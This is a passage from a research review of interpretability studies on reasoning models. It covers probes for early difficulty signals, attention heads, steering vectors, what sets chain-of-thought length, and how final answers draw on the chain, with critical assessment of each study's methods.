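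It is not clear how general this signal is. On GSM8K, the probe ranked 53% of pairs correctly (45% to 61%). On the logic questions, when tested with a closely related model, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, it ranked 57% correctly (46% to 67%). Both results are consistent with either chance or a modest effect. Kirin did not run the same test on an ordinary model, so the difference from Bulut's results could come from the looping, the logic task, the larger number of tokens or the averaging of hidden states.

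An early signal about the attempt would help decide which of several attempts to finish. Kirin tried this on 180 harder logic questions, using a different probe trained to rank finished answers. The model began six answers to each question, and Kirin used the probe to select two to continue after 80 tokens, then to choose between the finished versions. This solved 45.6% of the questions, a better result than 95% of random choices of which two to keep. Finishing three answers and using the probe to choose among them solved 40.6%, but the interval for the difference ran from −2 to +12 percentage points.

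## Whether the model uses the early signal

A probe can detect the early signal even if the model doesn't use it. The evidence that models use the signal comes mainly from experiments that change the parts of the model that seem to carry it. Researchers have also examined whether the signal sets the length of the chain of thought and whether models can report it.

### Attention heads that favour hard or easy problems

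Lee and colleagues looked for the attention heads behind their difficulty probe. In each layer, a matrix turns the outputs of all the heads into one vector, which the model adds to the hidden state. This step is linear, so the vector is a sum with one part for each head. To isolate a head, the researchers set the outputs of the other heads to zero and measured how far the remaining part, at the last prompt token, lay along the probe's direction:

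score of head i = (z(i) · w) / length of w,

where z(i) is the head's part of the vector and w is the probe's list of weights. They then compared problems at difficulty levels 9 and 3:

preference of head i = average score at level 9 − average score at level 3.

A head that scores 0.9 on hard problems and 0.2 on easy ones has a preference of 0.7 for hard problems. In the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, heads 10 to 13 scored higher on easy problems, while heads 7, 8, 16 and 23 scored higher on hard ones. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had no clear pattern, apart from one head that scored higher on hard problems.

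Heads 10 to 13 had the opposite preference in the DeepSeek model trained from a Qwen model. Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that further training redistributes the perception of difficulty among the heads. But each model has its own probe, so the reversal could come from a change in the probe's direction or in the heads.

The pattern was clearest in the last layer, and Lee and colleagues conclude that this layer matters most. However, the method is biased toward that layer because the probe's direction comes from it. An earlier head could matter just as much by changing what later layers compute, but its score would not include that effect.

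The researchers next tried to change the model's estimate of difficulty. To raise it, they multiplied the outputs of the four "hard" heads by 2 and those of the four "easy" heads by 0.1. The probe's average estimate for level-3 problems rose from 2.7 to 3.8, and the opposite scaling lowered it to 1.6. For level-9 problems, the estimate rose from 9.6 to 10.2 with the first scaling and fell to 7.1 with the opposite one.

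Lee and colleagues call this causal evidence that the heads specialise in perceiving difficulty. But the probe reads the same layer that they edited. If H is the total that the hard heads contribute to the probe's estimate and E is the total from the easy heads, the scaling directly changes the estimate by

H − 0.9 × E.

With H = 0.5 and E = −0.6, the estimate rises by 0.5 + 0.54 = 1.04 whether or not the model uses it. Only the feed-forward network in the same layer could alter this result. No layers follow that could use the changed estimate, so the edit can affect the reply only through the next-token probabilities.

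Lee and colleagues tested the scaling with another probe and different problems to check that the result did not depend on the probe used to choose the heads. They also scaled randomly chosen heads, and heads with outputs similar in size to those of the selected heads. The table gives the average change in the new probe's estimate.

| Intended change and heads scaled | Qwen | DeepSeek model | Llama |
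|---|---|---|---|
| Easier: selected heads | −0.135 | −0.653 | −0.273 |
| Easier: heads of similar size | −0.158 | +0.537 | −0.056 |
| Easier: random heads | −0.370 | −0.073 | +0.010 |
| Harder: selected heads | −0.045 | +0.379 | +0.003 |
| Harder: heads of similar size | +0.064 | +0.833 | −0.030 |
| Harder: random heads | −0.139 | +0.039 | −0.082 |

Lee and colleagues report that the control heads had much weaker effects than the selected heads or moved the difficulty estimate in the opposite direction. This is true for the DeepSeek model and Llama when the aim was to lower the estimate, but not for Qwen, the model in the main experiment. Random heads lowered Qwen's estimate almost three times as much as the selected heads did, and scaling the selected heads to raise the estimate lowered it slightly. In the DeepSeek model, control heads of similar size raised the estimate more than twice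 as much as the selected heads did.

The effects on behaviour are also inconsistent. In the first experiment, making problems at levels 3 to 5 seem harder shortened Qwen's replies by 3% to 15%. Lee and colleagues suggest that the model gives up early on problems that seem hard. Yet in the later test, making problems seem easier also shortened Qwen's replies, by 108 tokens on average. Making problems seem harder lengthened Llama's replies by 267 tokens, but shortened the DeepSeek model's by 101 compared with scaling heads of similar size.

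Llama's result is especially hard to attribute to perceived difficulty, because the intervention that added 267 tokens changed the probe's estimate by only 0.003. These heads affect what the models write, but the experiments don't show that they do so by carrying information about difficulty.

### Steering towards "easy"

Lugoloobi and Russell steered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B along the direction of a probe for human difficulty. They multiplied the probe's weights by a number from −3 ("easier") to +3 ("harder"), added the result to the hidden states, and measured the model's accuracy on MATH500. Steering towards "easy" improved accuracy at every level of predicted difficulty, most clearly at −3. Steering towards "hard" reduced accuracy on medium and hard problems, except at +1, where accuracy on hard problems rose.

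These results show that the direction affects the model's behaviour, but the effect may have little to do with difficulty. In one example, the model had to find how many positive numbers are in a list if they add up to 96, their squares add up to 144 and their cubes add up to 216. The answer is 64, because every number must be 1.5. Without steering, the model repeated a single word until it reached the length limit. With steering at −3, it wrote a short solution with some Python code and gave the correct answer.

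Lugoloobi and Russell report that steering at −3 shortened the output and increased the amount of code on most questions. The improvement on hard problems is easier to explain if steering stopped the repetition or encouraged the model to write code than if it made the problems seem easier to the model. If the problems had seemed easier, the model might have put in less work and done worse on the hard ones.

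A useful check would be to leave out every problem on which the unsteered model repeated itself and see whether steering still improved accuracy. Another would be to add random vectors of the same size, since adding any vector of that size might break a loop of repeated words. Lugoloobi and Russell acknowledge that the effect may be specific to this model.

*Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* compares steering along three directions: the probe's difficulty direction, a random direction, and one at right angles to the probe's. Steering more strongly along the probe's direction had no larger effect on the paths of the hidden states. The effects of the three directions were statistically indistinguishable, and the average chain of thought stayed between 38,000 and 41,000 tokens in every case. The researchers conclude that the model does not use the decodable difficulty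 direction to adapt its reasoning.

This conclusion may be too strong, because the best direction for reading a property can be a poor one for changing it. Suppose one number in the hidden state equals difficulty plus an unrelated quantity, and another equals the unrelated quantity alone. A probe with weights (1, −1) subtracts the second from the first and recovers difficulty exactly. But when difficulty rises by 1, the hidden state moves by (1, 0). Steering by (1, −1) therefore also changes the unrelated quantity, and produces a combination that may rarely occur in normal use.

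*On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) increased a signal related to confidence while models were writing their chains of thought. Replies became 8.4% to 20.0% shorter, and accuracy fell on the harder datasets. The paper suggests that higher confidence early in the chain makes models less likely to go back and correct important steps. We would expect this effect if the models used the signal to decide when to reconsider. But the researchers changed the signal during generation, so the result doesn't show that models use a signal from prefill.

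Directions that separate correct from incorrect reasoning have not proved reliable as controls. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026), steering along them helped on some problems and hurt on others, and no steering strength helped consistently.

### Predicting and changing the length of the chain

A reasoning model's chain of thought ends when the model produces a special end-of-thinking token, so the model can vary the length from problem to problem without instructions from the user. If the model uses its early information about difficulty, setting this length would be an obvious purpose.

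Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, tested this idea on QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Qwen team, and on Qwen models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. They trained a linear probe on the hidden state at the token that opens the chain of thought, which the chat template supplies, to predict how many reasoning tokens the model would write. On new MATH problems, the correlation between predicted and actual length was above 0.8 across a range of model sizes.

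Sheng and colleagues infer that the models plan the length in advance, but length can be predictable without a plan. The probe could be detecting features of problems that usually lead to long solutions. The main experiments also don't compare the probe with a predictor based only on the question's text, so they don't show how much the hidden states add.

The steering experiments are stronger evidence. Sheng and colleagues calculated the average hidden state at the same token for each of MATH's five difficulty levels, then subtracted the level-1 average from each of the others. At the layer where the four resulting vectors were most alike, their cosine similarities were about 0.99 (1 means exactly the same direction). Some similarity is inevitable because the same average was subtracted from all four. But the vectors got longer with each level, roughly in proportion to the extra tokens the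 model wrote, so the common direction orders the levels by difficulty.

The researchers averaged the four vectors, multiplied the average by a number λ from −0.2 to 0.2, and steered the model with the result. Negative values of λ shortened the chain of thought without changing the length of the final answer, and they generally reduced accuracy. Moderate positive values lengthened the chain and improved accuracy by 0.1 to 0.6 percentage points on MATH500 and by 1.3 to 5.8 points on the 2024 AIME, which has only 30 problems.

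The vector seems to work largely by changing when the model stops thinking. Before choosing a token, the model gives each candidate a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Steering with a positive λ lowered the logit of the end-of-thinking token, and a negative λ raised it. Steering changed this logit much more than the logits of randomly chosen tokens or of the token that ends the whole reply.

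Even a small change of this kind can matter over a long chain. If the chance of stopping at each step is q, the average number of steps is 1/q. Lowering the logit of an unlikely token by 0.2 multiplies its probability by about e^−0.2, or 0.82. The average chain would then be about 1/0.82 = 1.22 times as long. (This is a simplification, since a real model's chance of stopping varies greatly during the chain.)

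These results link a direction derived from difficulty labels to a specific effect on the chain of thought. They are better evidence that the model uses the signal than the head-scaling experiments are, because the researchers measured the effect in the model's behaviour rather than only in a probe's output. But a direction can control length without being the model's estimate of difficulty. Harder problems usually lead to longer chains, so the difference between the average hidden states for hard and easy problems may also reflect a general tendency to keep writing.

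To test whether the model sets the length of its chain of thought in advance, researchers could steer the hidden states during prefill but not during generation. If the chain still became longer or shorter, that would show that the early state has a lasting influence. Adding the vector while the model writes would show only that the direction can delay the end-of-thinking token at that point. Sheng and colleagues also acknowledge that the results come mainly from Qwen models.

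### The influence of the first token

The first word of the chain can also change its length. In *Beyond the Opening*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied two Qwen models and a Llama model, all trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. These models nearly always began their reasoning with "Okay," "Alright," "To" or "First." On GSM8K, chains that began with "Okay" or "Alright" were much longer than those that began with "To" or "First," and the difference remained when the researchers chose the first word.

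The first word might affect length only by leading to different sentences. To test this, Liu and colleagues took chains that began with "Okay" or "Alright," cut them off after 200 tokens, and replaced only the first token with "To" or "First." The model then continued from the edited text. The table gives the average number of further reasoning tokens on GSM8K, with final-answer accuracy in brackets.

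| Model | Original first token | Replaced with "To" | Replaced with "First" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5B | 1,461 (88.6%) | 419 (86.3%) | 525 (86.9%) |
| Qwen, 7B | 1,019 (94.8%) | 483 (93.7%) | 347 (94.5%) |
| Llama, 8B | 1,348 (89.0%) | 683 (86.6%) | 666 (85.9%) |

The replacement cut the remaining reasoning by about half or more, although the other 199 tokens were the same. Accuracy fell by at most 3.1 percentage points, so the edit did not simply disrupt the model. The reverse edit lengthened the chains. On MATH-500, replacing "To" or "First" with "Okay" in chains from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model raised the average remaining length from 240 to 1,104 tokens and accuracy from 71.3% to 79.9%. The effect was weaker on programming tasks, where switching to "To" or "First" shortened the remaining reasoning by only 5% to 13%.

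To trace how the first word's influence persists, Liu and colleagues compared the model's next-token probabilities at each position in a chain when it opened with "First" and when it opened with "Okay," keeping the rest of the text the same. The 10% of positions with the largest differences accounted for about 69% to 82% of the total difference. When the researchers prevented the most sensitive positions from attending to the first token, the gap in length between chains with the two openings shrank by 51% to 96%. The first word therefore continues to affect the model's output during generation.

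All attempts at a problem start from the same prefill hidden states, whichever first word the researchers choose. The early state therefore does not fix the length of the chain, and the word "plan" is misleading if it implies otherwise. The 0.8 correlations that Sheng and colleagues found are still possible because they were measured across different problems. Average length can depend strongly on the problem even if attempts at the same problem vary widely in length.

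Prefill could also affect length through the first word, since it sets the probability of each possible first word. Suppose that chains starting with "Okay" average 1,500 tokens and those starting with "First" average 300. If a model starts with "Okay" on 80% of hard problems and "First" on the rest, its average length on hard problems is 0.8 × 1,500 + 0.2 × 300 = 1,260 tokens. If it starts with "Okay" on 20% of easy problems, its average on those is 540. Researchers could test this by checking whether steering the prefill states changes the first-word probabilities, and whether steering still changes length when the first word is fixed.

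### Does length follow the model's own difficulty?

Models wrote more on harder problems even before long reasoning became common. *HARP* (Yue, Madaan and colleagues, 2024) tested ten models on 4,780 problems from American mathematics competitions, grouped into six levels by their difficulty for humans. All ten models, including those that presumably had no special training to reason for longer, wrote longer chains of thought on harder problems. Human-written solutions also became longer with difficulty, so the models may have learned this pattern from solutions in their training data. Harder problems may also take more steps to write out.

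If a model used information about its own chance of failure, it should write longer chains of thought on problems it is more likely to fail. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B's output on the AMC problems was longer when the problems were harder for humans, and shorter when the model's actual success rate, or the rate a probe predicted from prefill, was higher. These relationships were stronger at higher reasoning effort.

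Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that the length of the model's output reflects human difficulty rather than the model's own risk of failure. They note that the model writes more on problems that people find hard, even when it can solve them reliably. But it also writes more on problems it is more likely to fail, as one would expect if length depended on how hard the problem is for the model. Human difficulty may predict length better, but to separate the two, one would have to compare problems with the same success rate and different human difficulty.

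Chain-of-thought length may also depend on how familiar a problem is. *Performative Thinking?* (2025) studied models trained to solve mazes. Length appeared to increase with a maze's complexity when the test mazes resembled those in training, but this relationship disappeared when the mazes were generated in less similar ways. If harder problems also tend to be less like its training data, a model could therefore write more on them without estimating how much work they need.

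*To Think or Not to Think* (2026) compared shorter and longer answers to the same questions. Length made little difference to accuracy on easy questions, which the model usually solved anyway, or on the hardest ones, which it almost always failed. It mattered most on questions the model could sometimes solve, where accuracy was highest when the reasoning was about as long as in a typical correct answer, or slightly shorter. A model that used tokens efficiently would therefore write most on problems it could sometimes solve, and less on problems it was almost certain to fail.

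Some models write less reasoning on very hard problems than on moderately hard ones. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini wrote more reasoning as puzzles became more complex, up to a threshold that differed between models. Beyond that threshold, they usually wrote less, although they were well below their length limits.

The same pattern appears in some newer models. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) sorts problems by difficulty into four levels, from 0 to 3. In failed attempts, Claude Opus 4.6's average output fell from 101,700 tokens at the easiest level to 73,900 at the hardest, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 31,300 to 19,900. DeepSeek V4 Pro's fell from 79,100 to 54,800 in failed attempts, but only from 62,800 to 54,800 across all attempts. Kimi K2.6's average across all attempts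 rose from 59,200 to 64,100.

In *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), models wrote more on harder puzzles even as their accuracy fell sharply. GPT-5's accuracy dropped from 83.8% on the easiest puzzles to 5.7% on the hardest, and three other models solved fewer than 1% of the hardest. Across the models, average output rose from roughly 4,000–11,000 tokens to 20,000–61,000. Lee and colleagues also found that some models wrote less beyond a certain difficulty, while others kept writing more.

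A model that writes less on a very hard problem may be using an early estimate that it will fail, or it may start normally and give up after several approaches don't work. Total length cannot show which is happening. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* found that models changed strategy more often per 1,000 tokens on harder problems, which suggests that they abandoned each approach sooner. This is consistent with giving up partway through, but an early signal could also make a model more willing to abandon an approach.

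### What models predict when asked

A model that could use its early signal freely might also be able to state its chance of success before starting. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python tasks, and separately had them attempt the tasks. The models either lacked extended reasoning or had their reasoning budget set to zero, so they had little opportunity to work on a task before estimating.

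All the models overestimated their success rates. More capable Claude models tended to be less overconfident, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend. More capable Claude models were also better at ranking the tasks by their chance of success, although most Claude models still did worse at this than several Llama and GPT models.

A model's estimates can all be too high and still rank the tasks correctly, so high estimates aren't evidence that it lacks information about difficulty. When Zhu and colleagues asked a model directly, its rankings were near chance, which is better evidence that its reports don't draw on the information a probe can find.

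Newer models are also overconfident about longer tasks. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models read descriptions of command-line tasks and estimated their chance of success before acting. On the easier of two benchmarks, the average estimate was 13 percentage points too high for GLM-5.2 and 38 points too high for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. On the harder benchmark, the gaps were 15 and 41 points. All the models lowered their estimates on the harder benchmark, so they responded to difficulty, but not by enough. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) also found that AI agents systematically overestimate their success.

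Even an accurate estimate wouldn't prove that a model had read its own internal state, since it could judge from the task description or from general knowledge about language models. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) tested for such self-knowledge by asking models to predict their own behaviour on a range of evaluations. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.24 with their actual behaviour when they saw the exact questions, and 0.19 when they saw a record of their past results instead. A different model, Claude Sonnet 4, predicted better from the same records, with a correlation of 0.28. Models also predicted their own behaviour no better from their own records than from another model's. In these tests, the useful information came from the questions and the records, and there was no sign that models had special access to their own states.

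*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) argues that confidence influences what models do. However, the models gave their verbal confidence ratings after answering, with their previous answer in the prompt. These ratings can depend on the answer itself, so they don't measure the information the model had about the problem at the end of the original prefill.

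## What attention shows about how answers draw on the chain of thought

A model can use its chain of thought in the final answer only through attention, since nothing else in the network moves information between tokens. Researchers can record every attention weight in an open model, so attention looks like a direct way to measure how much an answer depends on the chain and whether it depends more when the problem is hard.

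### Attention shares and the length of the chain

For each answer token, a head's attention weights sum to 1. The attention share of a segment of the text, such as the question or the chain of thought, is the sum of the weights on its tokens.

Take the cupcake problem again, and suppose that the model is about to write "25". The table shows invented shares for two heads.

| Segment | Head A | Head B | Average |
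|---|---|---|---|
| Start-of-text token | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Question | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.075 |
| Chain of thought | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.475 |
| Answer so far | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The average share for the chain, 0.475, describes neither head well, and an average over hundreds of heads can also hide the few that matter for the answer. Head B might give most of its weight to the "3" and "2" that the model wrote in the chain, while head A's smaller share might fall on commas.

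A large attention weight also doesn't mean that much information moves. Many models attend heavily to the start-of-text token, a pattern known as an attention sink. This token comes before the question, so its hidden states cannot contain anything about it. A small weight on the question can mislead too, because the chain's tokens have already attended to the question and an answer token can get that information from them.

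The chain's share of attention also depends on its length. Suppose a head ignores content and gives equal weight to every available token, and the question has 60 tokens and the answer so far has 40. A 200-token chain would receive 200/300 of the attention, or 67%, while a 1,900-token chain would receive 1,900/2,000, or 95%. Since models usually write longer chains on harder problems, the chain's share could rise with difficulty even if answers to harder problems depended on the chain no more than answers to easier ones.

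### Heads that follow the chain

In *From Reasoning to Answer*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied three models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs: a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and Qwen models with 7 billion and 1.5 billion. They first checked that the chain of thought helps by replacing it with a short statement that the model had finished thinking. When the models always picked the most likely token, the chain raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 77.5% to 94.1% for the Llama model, from 84.8% to 95.4% for the larger Qwen model and from 86.8% to 95.6% for the smaller one.

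The smallest model probably scored highest because the researchers discarded replies that were unfinished or in the wrong format, which removes many of the problems that need the longest chains. In their main runs, only 355 to 457 of the 500 problems remained, depending on the model.

Zhang and colleagues then averaged the attention from all answer tokens over every head and layer, using 100 problems per model. Answer tokens attended most to other answer tokens, but also substantially to the chain, and relatively little to the question. They suggest that the question may get less attention because it is further away and shorter, so length bias could explain part of the difference between the chain and the question.

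In each model, the ten heads that gave the largest share of their attention to the chain of thought were mostly in the middle layers, such as layers 8 to 16 of the Llama model. Some heads in the first layers also had large shares, but they spread their attention almost evenly over earlier tokens, including punctuation and prepositions, so their shares were large mainly because the chain was long.

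Zhang and colleagues call the middle-layer heads "reasoning-focus heads". For each model, they plotted one head's attention on three problems. As the model wrote its answer, the head's attention usually moved along the chain from beginning to end, forming a diagonal line on the plot. The line often stopped near words such as "wait" or "alternatively", where the chain turned to checking the result or trying another method.

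A diagonal line is good evidence that the head responds to content, since a head that spread its attention evenly would not produce one. But in these models the answer section usually restates the solution found in the chain of thought. A head that attends to the matching passage during this restatement would produce the same line, even if the model could have reached the result without that passage.

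One failed attempt shows how a reasoning-focus head might help find the source of an error. The smallest model had to simplify 4(3r³ + 5r − 6) − 6(2r³ − r² + 4r) into the form Ar² + Br + C. The correct answer is 6r² − 4r − 24, but the model left out the −24 after writing "C is 0" in its chain of thought. Averaged over all heads, attention before this phrase fell mostly on nearby words, but one reasoning-focus head attended strongly to an earlier remark that 0r³ is just 0 and can be ignored. Zhang and colleagues infer that the model confused the missing r³ term with the constant. This is plausible, but they did not test it by blocking attention to the remark. The reasoning-focus heads also attended to the correct "−24", so attention alone doesn't explain why the model didn't use it.

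### Changing hidden states in the chain

To test whether the answer depends on the chain, Zhang and colleagues used activation patching, the method Kudo and colleagues used to trace arithmetic results. They wrote pairs of simple questions with different answers, such as whether a pentagon has 5 or 6 sides and whether a hexagon has 5 or 6 sides. The model wrote a chain and an answer for each question. The researchers made both texts the same length, with the same closing phrases, then copied hidden states from the pentagon run into the hexagon run.

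They measured the effect with the logits, the model's scores for candidate tokens. Let D be the logit of "5" minus the logit of "6". Then

effect = (D after patching − D for hexagon) / (D for pentagon − D for hexagon).

An effect of 0 means patching changed nothing, and an effect of 1 means the hexagon run now favours "5" as strongly as the pentagon run did. In the pentagon example, patching the one token in the chain that stated the answer had an effect of up to about 0.5.

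Zhang and colleagues describe this as highly effective in flipping the answer, but whether the answer flips depends on the starting values of D. If D were 4 for the pentagon and −4 for the hexagon, an effect of 0.5 would bring D to 0, where the model is equally likely to give either answer. The result still shows that a single token in the chain can strongly influence the answer.

The effect of patching at different layers fits the attention results. Patching the chain's token worked in the earlier layers and lost its effect in later ones. Patching the last tokens before the answer began to work at about the depth where that effect faded, which suggests that the middle layers move the result from the chain to the answer. The pattern was similar across the 22 to 67 question pairs that Zhang and colleagues kept for each model.

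However, the patched token states the conclusion itself. The experiment is good evidence that these models can copy a stated result from the chain, but it doesn't test whether they need the steps that led to it. The effect was also stronger when the result appeared in the same notation in the chain and the answer, which would make copying easier. The questions are so easy that a model could probably answer many of them without a chain.

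### Correct and incorrect answers

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked whether attention moves through the chain differently when the answer is right, in *How Do Answer Tokens Read Reasoning Traces?* They used two of the same DeepSeek models and Qwen3-4B-Thinking, mainly on GSM8K, and looked at the middle-to-late layers.

For each answer token, they considered only the attention that falls on the chain and rescaled those weights to sum to 1. They then calculated the average position of that attention:

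centre of attention = sum of (position in the chain × rescaled weight),

where position runs from 0 at the start of the chain to 1 at the end. If an answer token gives weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 to tokens at positions 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8, its centre of attention is 0.02 + 0.20 + 0.24 = 0.46. Because of the rescaling, a long chain does not get a higher score just for attracting more total attention.

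In correct solutions, the centre usually moved steadily forward as the model wrote its answer. Attention also kept returning to a few important places, such as the problem's conditions, the plan and the conclusion. In most incorrect solutions, attention was scattered and the centre did not move steadily.

Three people judged whether solutions by the 8-billion-parameter Llama model showed this orderly pattern. The table leaves out three randomly sampled solutions on which they disagreed.

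| Sample | Correct, with pattern | Correct, without | Incorrect, with pattern | Incorrect, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 random solutions | 159 | 12 | 3 | 23 |
| 50 correct and 50 incorrect | 48 | 2 | 4 | 46 |

In the random sample, the pattern appeared in 93% of the correct solutions and 12% of the incorrect ones. This is a strong association, but difficulty could explain much of it. A hard problem may lead to both a long, disorganised chain and a wrong answer. The attention pattern could then reflect the state of the chain without affecting the answer. Comparing correct and incorrect solutions to the same problem would remove difficulty as an explanation. Judges also identified the pattern by eye, so it matters whether they knew which answers were correct.

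Chen and colleagues describe one unusual case in which the chain finally reached the right result, 35 cubes, but the answer section was wrong. Attention was scattered in this case too. The chain had switched between 22 and 35 several times, so the model had written good reasons for both. A correct chain therefore doesn't guarantee a correct answer, though one example can't show that scattered attention caused the mistake.

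Chen and colleagues also tried to improve accuracy by steering. They scored solutions on how orderly the attention was and on whether it fell on steps that other language models had labelled as good or bad. They took the average hidden state of high-scoring correct solutions, subtracted the average for low-scoring incorrect ones, and added the difference to the model's hidden states as it ran. Accuracy on three sets of maths problems rose by 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points.

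Much of this gain doesn't depend on attention, since vectors from ordinary correct and incorrect solutions, without the attention scores, already improved accuracy in nearly every case. Using the scores added another 0.6 to 1.4 points, but the method that used them also steered the chain and the answer with separate vectors, which may account for some of the difference. The steering changes hidden states rather than attention weights, so it is only indirect evidence that orderly attention makes answers more accurate.

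### Sentences that later reasoning attends to

An answer may depend on a sentence early in the chain without attending to it, if that sentence shaped everything the model wrote afterwards. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) therefore studied links between sentences within the chain. They used a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on R1's outputs and ten MATH problems that it solved 25% to 75% of the time. They took one correct and one incorrect chain for each problem, and the 20 chains averaged 144 sentences.

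Their main measure of a sentence's importance uses final answers, not attention. They generated 100 continuations that kept the sentence and 100 that started just before it. From the second set, they considered only those in which the model wrote a sentence with a different meaning in its place. The original sentence is important if the two sets lead to different final answers.

In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first multiplied 5 digits by 4 bits each to get 20. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 is 0110 in binary and its leading zero doesn't count. In the most important sentence, the model proposed converting the number to decimal first. That sentence contained no calculation, but it put the model on a path to the right answer. More generally, sentences in which the model planned or expressed uncertainty were more important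 than those in which it calculated.

Bogdan and colleagues then looked for attention heads that focus on a few sentences. For each head, they calculated how much attention each sentence received from sentences at least four positions later. They ranked the heads by kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a few values are far larger than the rest, and called the top ones "receiver heads". The ranking was fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.67 between one half of the problems and the other.

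Receiver heads gave the most attention to sentences that made plans, expressed uncertainty or checked earlier work, and very little to calculations. The 16 strongest heads tended to attend most to the same sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60. But randomly chosen heads had a correlation of 0.45, so much of this agreement is not specific to receiver heads.

Sentences that received more attention from receiver heads tended to have more influence on later sentences in the resampling test. The average correlation was only 0.22, though it was positive in 18 of the 20 chains, so attention is a weak guide to which sentences matter. A sentence's position complicates the comparison, because later sentences share attention with more earlier text but are also closer to the sentences that follow them. Bogdan and colleagues found no sign that position invalidated their results, but they made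 only a small correction for it.

Switching heads off is a more direct test. The researchers compared switching off receiver heads with switching off other heads from the same layers, using 32 MATH problems with 16 attempts at each. The model has 1,920 heads and answered correctly in 64.1% of attempts with all of them on.

| Heads switched off | Accuracy without receiver heads | Accuracy without other heads |
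|---|---|---|
| 256 | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| 512 | 27.7% | 37.3% |

Switching off 512 receiver heads, over a quarter of the model's heads, lowered accuracy more than switching off 512 other heads (p = 0.02). Switching off 128 heads of either kind did not change accuracy significantly. Receiver heads therefore seem to contribute to reasoning, but the model does not depend on a small group of them.

### Suppressing attention to a sentence

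Bogdan and colleagues also blocked all attention to one sentence, in every head and layer, and measured how the model's next-token probabilities changed in each later sentence. They used the KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they differ. If two candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 before the change and 0.5 each after it, the divergence is

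0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5) = 0.19.

This test keeps the text of the later sentences fixed, so it is meant to isolate the direct effect of one sentence on another. Resampling also captures indirect effects, in which a sentence changes what the model writes next, and that text changes the rest.

In the base-16 problem, blocking attention revealed links between the first doubts about the answer 20, the later discovery that 19 and 20 disagreed, and the explanation of the difference. Across all 20 chains, the average correlation between the results of blocking attention and those of resampling was 0.20, rising to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Bogdan and colleagues regard these correlations as substantial because the two methods measure partly different things and resampling is noisy. They acknowledge that blocking a whole sentence puts the model in a situation that does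 not normally occur.

*ReasoningFlow* (2026) compared the suppression scores with links between each step and the earlier steps it builds on, as judged from the text. For the reasoning model QwQ-32B on AIME problems, the scores predicted these links better than chance, but not significantly better than choosing the nearest earlier steps. Distance could also explain some of the agreement between suppression and resampling, because nearby sentences are likely to have stronger effects under both methods.

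The suppression results could still be right, because a sentence can refer to an earlier step that the model doesn't need, and the model can rely on a step that the text doesn't mention. But the comparison shows that researchers should test any map of links between sentences against a baseline that uses only the distance between them.

### The case that the chain has little influence

In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) offer a more sceptical interpretation. They call a model's reasoning rigid if its answer stays the same whatever happens to the chain. For part of their evidence, they examined the internals of a model on 15 GSM8K problems, using the same 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model as Zhang and colleagues.

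At the final answer token, an average of 29% of attention went to the chain and 71% to the question. Basu and Chakraborty then used the logit lens, which converts an intermediate layer's hidden state into next-token scores as if that layer were the last. The model's top prediction stopped changing at layer 7 of 28, but the hidden states of the chain and the answer token were most similar at layer 26. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that the model's answer was fixed before information from the chain reached it.

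This conclusion doesn't follow, because layers measure depth in the network rather than time. By the time the model processes the final answer token, it has already written the chain, and its attention heads can draw on the chain from the first layer onwards. If the chain ends with the answer 25, the model could copy "25" by layer 7. We would therefore expect an early prediction if the model read its answer from the chain. To show that the answer came from the question alone, Basu and Chakraborty would have to find the same prediction without the chain.

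High similarity at layer 26 is also weak evidence of when information arrives. Two hidden states can become similar because the model is about to output similar tokens, and one state can receive information from another without resembling it.

The 29% figure is also hard to interpret. The two shares add up to 100%, so one of them must include attention to the start-of-text token unless the study excluded it. If that token counts as part of the question, most of the 71% could come from it acting as an attention sink. Zhang and colleagues, who counted the token separately, found that the same model gave less attention to the question than to the chain. They used different problems and averaged over the whole answer, so the two results don't directly contradict each other, but they show how much an attention share depends on which tokens researchers count.

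### Shuffling the chain

Basu and Chakraborty's most useful contribution to the attention evidence is a control in which they randomly reorder the sentences of the chain of thought and again measure the final answer token's attention to it. Shuffling doesn't change the chain's length, so length cannot explain a difference in attention. They take a large difference as a sign that the model processes the chain's content, and a small one as a sign that it attends to the chain's position.

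They applied this control to three models, with 50 examples from each of five tasks. They measured how much attention to the chain drops, apparently between layers. The table gives the drop for the real chain minus the drop for the shuffled one, in percentage points.

| Task | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Common-sense questions (CommonsenseQA) | 8 | 15 | 3 |
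| Science questions (ARC) | 12 | 12 | 6 |
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 19 | 11 | 3 |
| Medical questions (MedQA) | 3 | 5 | 2 |

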